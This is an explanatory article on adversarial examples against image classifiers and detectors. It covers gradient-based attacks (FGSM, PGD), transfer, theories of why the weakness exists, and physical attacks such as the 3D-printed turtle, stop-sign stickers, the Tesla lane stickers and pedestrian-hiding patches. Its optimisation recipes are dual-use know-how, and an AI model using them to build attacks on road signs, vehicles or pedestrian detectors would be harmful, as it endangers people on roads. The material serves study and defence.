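# Adversarial inputs against learned recognition systems: from misclassified laboratory images to attacks in the field

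## How learned classifiers are made to misclassify images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a learned model gets it wrong. The model may name the object in a photograph, find pedestrians in a video frame or read road signs. The input may be an image file with slightly changed pixel values, a printed sticker on a sign, or a vehicle painted unlike anything in the model's training data. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give nearly any answer the experimenters chose.

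Researchers still disagree about what adversarial inputs mean for cameras outside the laboratory. Some hold that computed patterns still work when printed and on real objects. Others think the laboratory results overstate the danger, because the experiments give the attacker knowledge and control that real attackers seldom have. A third group thinks the computation matters little, because an attacker can often defeat a system just by showing it something absent from its training data. Judging between these views requires knowing how a classifier turns pixels into an answer and how someone who understands that process can change the answer.

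### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each value in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "panda", "school bus" or "ostrich".

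The function works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products in many combinations, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer's sums are the scores. A formula called softmax rescales them into positive numbers that add up to one, and the label with the largest number is the answer. Researchers call that number the model's confidence, which is a little misleading because nothing in the formula makes it small when the picture is meaningless. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random static to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, and its average confidence on those images was 92.8%.

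The weights, often tens of millions of them, are set by training. Developers start with random weights and a large collection of labelled pictures. For each picture they compute a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Developers then compute the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. They move every weight a small distance against its slope and repeat the process with the next pictures, millions of times over. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, which makes both training and the attacks described below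 practical.

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, while a detector also locates objects. The detector scores many candidate regions and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, after dropping those whose confidence is below a threshold. It can therefore fail in ways that a classifier can't. In a hiding attack, the attacker pushes the confidence of every box around an object below the threshold, so the detector misses the object. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that isn't there. The mathematics is nearly the same as for classifiers, except that the attacker uses a different loss, so the rest of this explanation covers only classifiers.

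Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on test pictures that they held back from training. The training and test pictures come from the same sources, and the range and frequency of inputs they represent is called the training distribution. Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on further pictures drawn from that distribution. A finished product also has an operating range, which is the set of distances, light, weather, speeds and object types for which engineers designed and tested it. A classifier can misclassify an input from outside the training distribution even if nobody computed that input to fool it.

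Accuracy is an average over pictures that nobody chose for their difficulty, but an adversary looks for difficult ones. If each of the 150,528 values in a test photograph can move up or down by at most two brightness steps, each has five possible settings (fewer at the ends of the scale). The number of pictures this allows has more than 105,000 digits, and a person would take any of them for the original, but the accuracy test checks only one. Researchers therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every permitted change that a strong attack program can find. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives both figures for a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network design. On the photograph collection ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy is 76.52%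 and its robust accuracy is 0%.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker can instead raise the loss by keeping the weights fixed and changing the picture. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for each pixel value as easily as for each weight, and the attacker uses the pixel slopes to decide whether to increase or decrease each value.

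Suppose the attacker may change every value by at most ε, and write δ for the change, which the literature calls the perturbation. For small changes the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the picture:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the slopes, and together they form the gradient ∇L. The terms do not interact, so the attacker can maximise each of them separately. Where a slope is positive, the best choice is to raise that value by the full ε; where it is negative, to lower it by the full ε. The whole solution fits in one line:

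x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with this derivation. Because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, even a value with a tiny slope changes by the full ε. If the limit applied to the overall length of the perturbation, the best step would follow the gradient itself. In practice, the attacker also clips the result to keep every value within the legal brightness range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and steps downhill, x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t)), which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes as a single step of gradient descent.

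One step relies on the straight line holding all the way out to ε. For a deep network it usually does not, so the stronger method takes many short steps and computes the slopes afresh at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The step size η is smaller than ε. The projection Π looks for values that have strayed more than ε from the original picture and puts them back at the limit, so that the total change never exceeds the allowance however long the procedure runs. This is projected gradient descent, still the standard attack in the field. (The name keeps "descent" although the attacker is climbing.)

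Why should such small changes matter? A purely linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, gives the cleanest answer. Let there be 150,528 input values, let every weight have size 0.001 with a positive or negative sign, and let ε be 2/255, two brightness steps. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight adds 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.0000078, at every value. All of these contributions point the same way, and the score moves by

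150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If changes to an image's 150,528 values all push a classifier's score in the same direction, and each moves it by about 0.0000078, the score moves by about 1.17. If the score is the log-odds of one label against another, this more than triples the odds. When changes of the same size have random signs, most of their effects cancel, and the total typically grows only with the square root of their number. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.0000078, or about 0.003. The aligned changes therefore have nearly 400 times the effect, although the two altered images look equally close to the original.

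The gap between aligned and random changes does not depend on the illustrative weight of 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues give the aligned shift as ε·m·n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. The same arithmetic explains why a system's makers learn so little from testing it with random noise. As a control, the team trained digit networks on images with random noise of size ε added to every pixel. The gradient sign attack still caused error rates of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

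### The first demonstrations

The 2013 experiments came before this formula and used a slower search. Szegedy and colleagues chose a label l and looked for the perturbation r that minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises any answer other than l. They adjusted c to find roughly the smallest perturbation that still produced l. They tested this on AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet contest the year before, using randomly selected photographs that it had labelled correctly. After the perturbation, AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps.

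Their most careful measurements used MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%, while random noise of 0.1, nearly twice that size, caused no errors on the same digits. In another comparison, they added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

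A year later, the gradient sign method made such images quick to compute. In the field's best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The error rates in the same paper came from much larger changes. On digits, the limit was ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily. At that limit, a simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of test digits, and a stronger network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1. For a linear classifier that separated threes from sevens, the method's straight-line approximation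 is exact, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

On large photographs, a single gradient step can cause only a limited share of errors, even when larger changes are allowed. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet for any ε (the maximum change per pixel) between 2 and 32 brightness levels. A sixteenfold increase in ε therefore adds few errors, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image soon stops being a good guide. Taking repeated steps removes most of this limit.

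This weakness has been known for more than a decade, and ordinary networks still have it. Besides the ResNet-50 above, Salvatore and colleagues report on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy whose robust accuracy is 0% when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. Developers can make networks more robust by adding adversarial examples to the training data. One of the most robust networks in the same comparison keeps 71.07% accuracy under that limit, so it gets nearly three in ten images wrong, either outright or under attack. The true share may be higher, because a better attack could be found. The team also examined CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. Starting from random static and following the gradient, they produced images that still look like static to a person but that CLIP matches to "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real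 photographs typically reach about 0.3 for simple captions. These are research models of moderate size, and their scores do not establish how the large multimodal systems of 2026 would fare, but they do show that the problem did not go away as accuracy rose.

### What the attacker has to know

Both formulas use the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack computed with full knowledge of the target's structure and parameters is called a white-box attack, and all the results above come from such attacks. Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of conference slides from Sandia National Laboratories, called most of the early work on misclassification unrealistic because it assumed an attacker who knows every internal parameter, can run the model at will and can alter any pixel of the file by any amount.

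A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals. Its difficulty depends on what the target returns. If the target returns a confidence for every label, an attacker can make small trial changes, observe how the confidences shift, and estimate the slopes, though this takes many queries. Kegelmeyer reserves the term "strict" black box for a system that returns only its top label, which provides much less information. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still train or download a different model for a similar task, called a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on it, and try the result on the target. When an attack computed on one model succeeds against a different one, this is called transfer.

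Adversarial images made to fool one network can also fool others, though early experiments found lower rates of transfer than its reputation suggests. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had different layouts, on one half, and network C, which had A's layout, on the other. Then they perturbed test digits until A misread every one, and showed the same perturbed digits to B and C. The table gives the share of digits that each network misread.

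| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B (same data, different layout) | Network C (different data, same layout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on A, as small as possible (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits, so the smallest perturbations barely carried over to network C, which had different training data. Enlarging them by a little over half raised C's error rate more than sevenfold. This makes sense because a minimal perturbation only just crosses network A's boundary between two labels, and C's boundary is in a slightly different place. An attacker who works through a surrogate network therefore has to make a larger change than the surrogate requires, which is easier to see.

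Goodfellow and colleagues found that models that misclassify the same adversarial image tend to give it the same wrong label. When they tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits computed for a maxout network, the two models chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. Combining models helped little. An ensemble of twelve networks, trained from different random starting points, still misclassified 87.9% of the images aimed at just one of them. But these twelve shared an architecture and a training set, and a commercial product whose maker publishes neither is harder to attack. A white-box success rate therefore doesn't show how often an outsider could fool such a product. The relevant measure is the transfer rate, or the success rate within a given number of queries.

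### A patch instead of a haze

The perturbations described so far make a tiny change to every pixel, so the attacker needs access to the image file. Someone in the street cannot, for example, brighten the sky in another person's camera image by two steps out of 255. An adversarial patch is instead a visible printed pattern that covers one area of the scene, within which the attacker can use any colours.

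In the linear example, a large change to a small patch can shift the score more than a faint change to the whole picture. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture and contains 7,500 values. If the area starts mid-grey, each value can move by 0.5 in whichever direction helps the attacker. With weights of 0.001, the score shifts by 7,500 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 3.75, about three times the shift from the faint change. Real networks are not linear, and a patch in a corner may have little influence on how they classify an object elsewhere in the frame. The tradeoff is still the same, because an attacker who accepts a visible change confined to a small area can alter each value there by much more.

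Unlike a faint perturbation fitted to one photograph, an adversarial patch has to work against backgrounds that its maker has not seen. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss over many pictures and patch positions, following the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels only. An attacker who plans to print the patch also averages over viewing angles and lighting.

### Why the weakness exists

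Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples sit in pockets of very low probability, scattered among ordinary pictures as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Random sampling would therefore almost never find one, even though one is always nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions. When they moved a picture steadily along the gradient sign direction, the classifier's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and once its answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a long stretch. The direction of the change mattered far more than the exact point it reached.

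From this they argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they are easy to train, but the ε·m·n calculation also roughly applies to a nearly linear function of many inputs. The success of a single step that takes little computation supports this view, as does its success on plain linear classifiers, where extreme non-linearity cannot be the cause. They also tried networks built from units that respond only near a stored example. These misread 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Salvatore and colleagues object that repeated steps work much better than a single step, which would not happen if near-linearity were the full explanation. Near-linearity explains why the first step helps an attacker, but not why later steps help so much.

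Other arguments explain adversarial inputs by the number of input dimensions, whatever the classifier's design. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies close to its edge, so if a classifier errs on any appreciable share of inputs, nearly every input has an error close by. The mathematics is sound given its assumptions about how the data are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the argument to attacks that aim at a chosen label, tests it in experiments, and finds that practice violates key assumptions behind the theory. It concludes that geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial inputs. Something besides input size must also matter, because networks that take inputs of the same size range from 0% to above 70% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

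Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the cause of these errors lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it helps to predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Features that detect ears and tails are presumably robust. They claim that photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not use, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. A network learns both kinds of feature because training favours anything that lowers the loss, and an attack reverses the faint ones.

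Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations exploit faint patterns that help to predict an image's class. They perturbed a training picture of a dog, for example, until a standard network labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label, although a person would still see a dog. They did the same throughout the training set, choosing the target labels at random. A new network trained from scratch on these pictures reached good accuracy on ordinary ones, which suggests that the perturbations carried information about real cats and were not just accidents of the first network. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features a robust network relies on, and ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. Their account explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will find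 the same faint patterns. They do not claim that it covers every case, and they cite work that constructed adversarial examples which exploit no such features.

Four years later Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether these patterns are useful to networks in general or only to those trained in one particular way. They built two training sets as Ilyas and colleagues had, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust ones. They trained models on each set by four methods, one with labels and three without, and compared each model's score with that of a model trained by the same method on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10 the robust features kept at least 79% of the natural score under every method, while the non-robust ones fell to 31% under the worst. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts. They also found that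 networks trained on the "robust" pictures lost most of their robustness under stronger attacks or other training methods, which weakens the companion experiment. The relabelling result still holds in a narrower form, since the faint patterns predict labels for networks trained on labels, as many working classifiers are.

A more recent explanation involves superposition, in which a layer with n units can represent more than n features by giving each feature a direction in the layer's space of activity rather than its own unit. More than n directions cannot all be at right angles in n dimensions, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. On ordinary pictures, few features are active at once and the interference stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker exploits this by slightly activating many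 interfering features that all push the same target. These small effects add up as in the linear example, but inside the network and repeatedly from layer to layer.

Classifiers may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Experiments tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, where superposition can be measured exactly and controlled by making the features rarer or more common. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, and training on adversarial examples lowered both. However, vulnerability dipped where features arranged themselves in opposite pairs, so the amount of superposition cannot be the only factor. In ResNet18, a real image network, superposition was measured indirectly, using a second network that breaks activity down into separate features. This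 second network was more accurate on robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that they have less superposition. Images attacked with projected gradient descent activated about 351 features in the last layer examined, compared with 126 for clean images.

The results from toy networks are convincing, but only for toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly finds, in controlled settings, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It also offers a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data constrain how features are arranged, so networks trained on similar data end up with similar interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. On its argument, adversarial training reduces superposition because the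 network abandons non-robust features and so has fewer to store. The features it dropped had interfered more than average, and those it kept lay close to the opposite-pair arrangement, which may be why that arrangement stood out in the toy networks. If this is right, the accounts based on faint predictive patterns and on superposition largely describe the same process, with the first explaining what a network takes from the data and the second how it stores it.

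Salvatore and colleagues recently proposed that images are easy to misclassify because the region of possible images a network assigns to each class extends in nearly every direction. Such a region passes close to nearly every point, so a picture of a dog is never far from the region for "cat". To measure the region assigned to a class with more than 90% probability, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%, then estimated along how many independent directions the resulting images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 directions out of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of one class. For the ResNet-50, they found more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. In a simplified model with ellipsoid-like regions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region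 falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions that were lower in dimension and further away, though even the most robust network's regions varied along some 250 directions.

The measurements of distance and dimension are not independent. When a region lies close to the static where the search begins, the search stops almost at once and the samples keep nearly all the variety of the static, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. Searches that started from photographs instead gave distances that closely tracked the first set, which supports the distance result but does not resolve the doubt about dimension. The evidence from the 18 networks is also correlational, since robust training changes many things in a network at once, including the shape of these regions. Superposition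 also lacks causal evidence outside the toy networks. A causal test would require changing the amount of superposition in a full-size network, with everything else held fixed, and measuring the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no method for making such an isolated change.

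## The case that computed patterns work in the physical world

The weakness is harder to exploit on a street than in an image file. The attacker controls only an object, and the printer, the light, the viewing angle and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the classifier. Each can easily shift pixel values by more than the one or two brightness steps that can fool a classifier in a file. Researchers who regard computed patterns as a practical threat accept this, but argue that an attacker can include these disturbances in the computation and look for a pattern that survives most of them. Their evidence began in 2016 with sheets of office paper and now includes road signs, model cars and patches that people wear.

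### Printed and re-photographed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried the simplest version of a physical attack. They printed ordinary and perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight in front. Software then cropped each picture out of the photograph, using codes printed in the corners. The attack was white-box, because they had the weights of the target, an ImageNet classifier called Inception v3. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, and the attack did not account for the effects of the printer or the camera.

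"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, with two methods that take many small steps. One of these only pushes the classifier away from the right label, while the other steers it towards the label it assigns the lowest probability. The paper reports results for changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel value.

| Method | Wrong on the perturbed files | Wrong on photographs of the perturbed prints | Wrong on photographs of the unaltered prints | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
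|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| Many steps, any wrong label | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, least likely label | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label attack, which takes many small steps, was the strongest on digital files but the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. Many small steps produce finely adjusted perturbations, and printing and photographing removes much of the fine adjustment. A one-step attack changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, which produces a cruder perturbation that survives the process better. Beyond the errors the classifier already made on unaltered prints, the one-step attack added about 43 percentage points of error, while the least-likely-label attack added only about 11.

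An attacker can choose which picture to use, so Kurakin and colleagues ran a second set of trials using only pictures that the classifier got right before the perturbation and confidently wrong after it. The one-step attack still worked in 94.9% of these photographs. In a separate test, they used software to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression, which degrade fine detail, could undo 80 to 90% of the attacks made with many steps.

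The team also held several prints up to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app's answers changed from right to wrong. They reported no success rate for this black-box demonstration. They described their figures as a lower bound, because an attacker who modelled the camera ought to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports that prediction on a small scale. It repeats the experiment with six pictures, an iPhone and limits between 2 and 16 brightness steps, but computes the loss on each picture after distortion by the printer and camera. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many of the conditions. The same perturbations worked poorly as digital files, which makes sense because they were fitted to the distorted pictures.

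### Averaging over viewpoints

These tests all used a flat page facing the camera. Lu and colleagues objected in 2017 that such perturbations stop working once the viewpoint changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues accepted this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and changed the attack to withstand changes in viewpoint. Their method, expectation over transformation, is the basis of nearly all later physical attacks.

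A transformation, t, is whatever happens to the object's appearance on its way to the classifier: a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light, camera noise. The attacker chooses a set T of transformations and how often each should occur. Where an ordinary attack looks for an input x′ that fools the classifier once, this one looks for an x′ that does well on average over T:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

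E is the average over the draws, and P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y\*. The second term penalises visible changes. In it, d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same transformation, on a colour scale built to match human perception, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For a solid object, x is the texture, the flat sheet of colours that covers its surface. One optimisation step for a toy turtle that should pass for a rifle runs like this:

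1. The program draws a batch of 40 views of the turtle, each with its own angle, distance and lighting. To save time it may reuse up to 32 of them from the step before.
2. It renders each view. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole rendering has the form Mx + b.
3. It runs the classifier on the 40 pictures and uses backpropagation to find how the log-probability of "rifle" would change with each picture pixel.
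4. Because Mx + b is linear, it can carry these slopes back through M to the texture. A patch of shell that is out of sight in a given view gets a slope of zero from it.
5. It averages the slopes over the 40 views, subtracts the slope of the visibility penalty, moves the texture a little in the resulting direction, and clips any value that has left the legal colour range.

Suppose one spot on the shell appears in four views, and the slopes of the "rifle" score with respect to the spot's redness are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The average is 0.15, so the step makes the spot redder, even though this lowers the score in one view. Another spot has slopes of 0.9, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.5. It affects the score more in every view, but its average slope is zero, so the step doesn't change it. Over many steps, the texture accumulates changes that raise the score from most sides and loses those that depend on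 one exact viewpoint.

The team tested the method in software on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label. They tested every altered picture under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, brightness, noise and shift. On average, the classifier (again Inception v3, with full access) gave the target label in 96.4% of the tests. For solid objects, they used ten digital models with 20 target labels each. The mean success rate over 100 poses was 83.4%, though some textures did far worse.

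They then printed two of the objects on a commercial colour 3D printer. Its colours varied from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors to T instead of correcting for the variation. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and raising and lowering it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it a turtle in 2%. For a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier labelled prints without the computed texture correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the attacker's target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

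These results are strong, but they cover only two small objects. The attack was robust to the conditions in T, and Athalye and colleagues say the method guarantees nothing outside them. T contained every rotation of the turtle and lighting from half to double strength, but its longest camera distance was only a fifth greater than its shortest. Widening T generally requires a larger and more visible change to the object, because the pattern must survive more conditions.

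### One pattern for any scene

A texture computed for one turtle is of no use on anything else. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that restriction by adding two things to the average, the scene and the position of the pattern within it:

maximise over p: E[ log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operation A applies transformation t to patch p and pastes it into picture x at location l. There is no penalty for making the patch visible. An attacker can compute such a patch once and publish it, and someone with no technical skill can print it.

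Brown and colleagues computed a patch to make image classifiers answer "toaster", using five ImageNet networks together, and tested it on the same five. For a black-box version, they used four networks and tested on the fifth. For every patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 test images. Both versions worked far better than a picture of an actual toaster, though a patch for unknown networks and arbitrary scenes has to be large. In the physical demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. That 99% is the network's confidence in one photograph, not an attack success rate, and VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. Brown and colleagues also tried a printed patch on another company's phone app, where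 it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" argues that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a scene containing several objects, so it learns to pick out the most prominent one. To the network, the patch is more prominent than any real object. On this account, a detector would list a toaster alongside the banana rather than miss the banana, so the patch would work for an appearing attack but not for a hiding attack. The paper also argues that people might not notice or recognize the attack, because many systems run with nobody checking each input and a passer-by might take the sticker for art.

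### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, moved the argument to a full-sized object that matters for safety. Their attacker may stick things on a road sign but can't touch the background or the camera. They compute the perturbation δ as follows:

minimise over δ: λ·‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*) ]

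M is a mask with ones where the stickers may go and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the change within the mask small. J is the loss for the target label y\*. The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles as well as artificially altered ones, because the team suspected that synthetic transformations alone would miss some physical effects. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in picture i.

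The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce, which are only some of the colours a screen can show. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from every colour on a list of printable ones. The score is the sum of these products. If a colour is on the list, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero. For example, if a printer can make only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 scores zero, while 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. Minimising the sum therefore moves the pattern towards colours that will print as intended.

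The team built two sign classifiers, one trained on 17 common American signs (91% accuracy) and one trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted (95.7%). They had full access to both. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre. They also filmed the stop sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They then tested attacks on a third classifier, Inception v3, using two household objects. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

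| Object and pattern | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, printed poster over the whole sign | American signs | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | American signs | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, stickers styled as graffiti | American signs | 10 of 15 | – |
| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | American signs | 11 of 15 | – |
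| Stop sign, black and white stickers | German signs | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Microwave with one sticker, as "phone" | Inception v3 | 9 of 10 | – |
| Coffee mug with one sticker, as "cash machine" | Inception v3 | 10 of 14 | – |

The American classifier read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The frames from the moving car matter most to the argument. Eykholt and colleagues reason that a vehicle will probably take a vote over several frames rather than act on one, so a pattern that fools the classifier in 84.8% of the frames will usually win the vote. This assumes that the attack's failures are scattered. The graffiti-style stickers failed only at close range, four times at 5 feet and once at 10, and worked in all seven photographs from 15 feet or more. A car that voted over frames from the last few metres could have read that sign correctly, although by then it might be too late to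 stop.

The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, so that it sat in the frame as it had during the computation. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of intended wrong answers fell to an average of 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. The rates for any wrong answer were 90% and 100%. The researchers left open whether the stickers would work on a classifier that the attacker could not inspect.

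### Road stickers and a production car

The targets described so far were research models, apart from one or two phone apps. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on a finished product, the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S. The researchers first added three tiny squares to the camera image, and the car's vision module reported a lane with high confidence. They then put stickers on a real road surface, and the car steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab presented this as a video demonstration, which shows that the attack can work but not how often it would.

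The researchers knew a great deal about their target and had two advantages that an outsider with only a roll of stickers would lack. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, describes root access to the Autopilot computer, which gives full control of its software, and an optimisation algorithm for computing adversarial inputs to the lane recognition and the automatic wipers.

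The lab failed to hide a lane from Tesla's lane recognition but succeeded in making one appear. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab at first judged the system robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lane lines. The same training appears to have made the system detect lanes from very little evidence, and three inconspicuous stickers were enough. Three small squares are a far simpler pattern than a toaster patch, so the test is better evidence that small markings can steer a real car than that the markings have to be computed.

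Tesla responded that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car and that a driver can take over at any time, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. The first objection hardly weakens the result, since a physical attacker would also alter the environment. The second is stronger for a system that requires an attentive driver, but it doesn't apply to a vehicle without one.

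### Pedestrian patches and vehicle camouflage in 2026

Recent work concentrates on attacks that hide objects from detectors, and on whether an attacker can compute a working pattern using surrogate models instead of the target itself, a question that Eykholt and colleagues left open.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute patches that attack three stages of a detector at once. The patches are designed to lower the detector's confidence in every box labelled "person", shift the boxes away from the real person, and disrupt the final step, in which the detector discards overlapping boxes. The researchers used mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and counted the detector's own output on unpatched pictures as 100%. In software tests on a set of pedestrian photographs, the patches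 reduced the score to between 0.89% and 28.40%, depending on the detector, when tested on the detector they were computed for, and to below 45% when tested on a different one.

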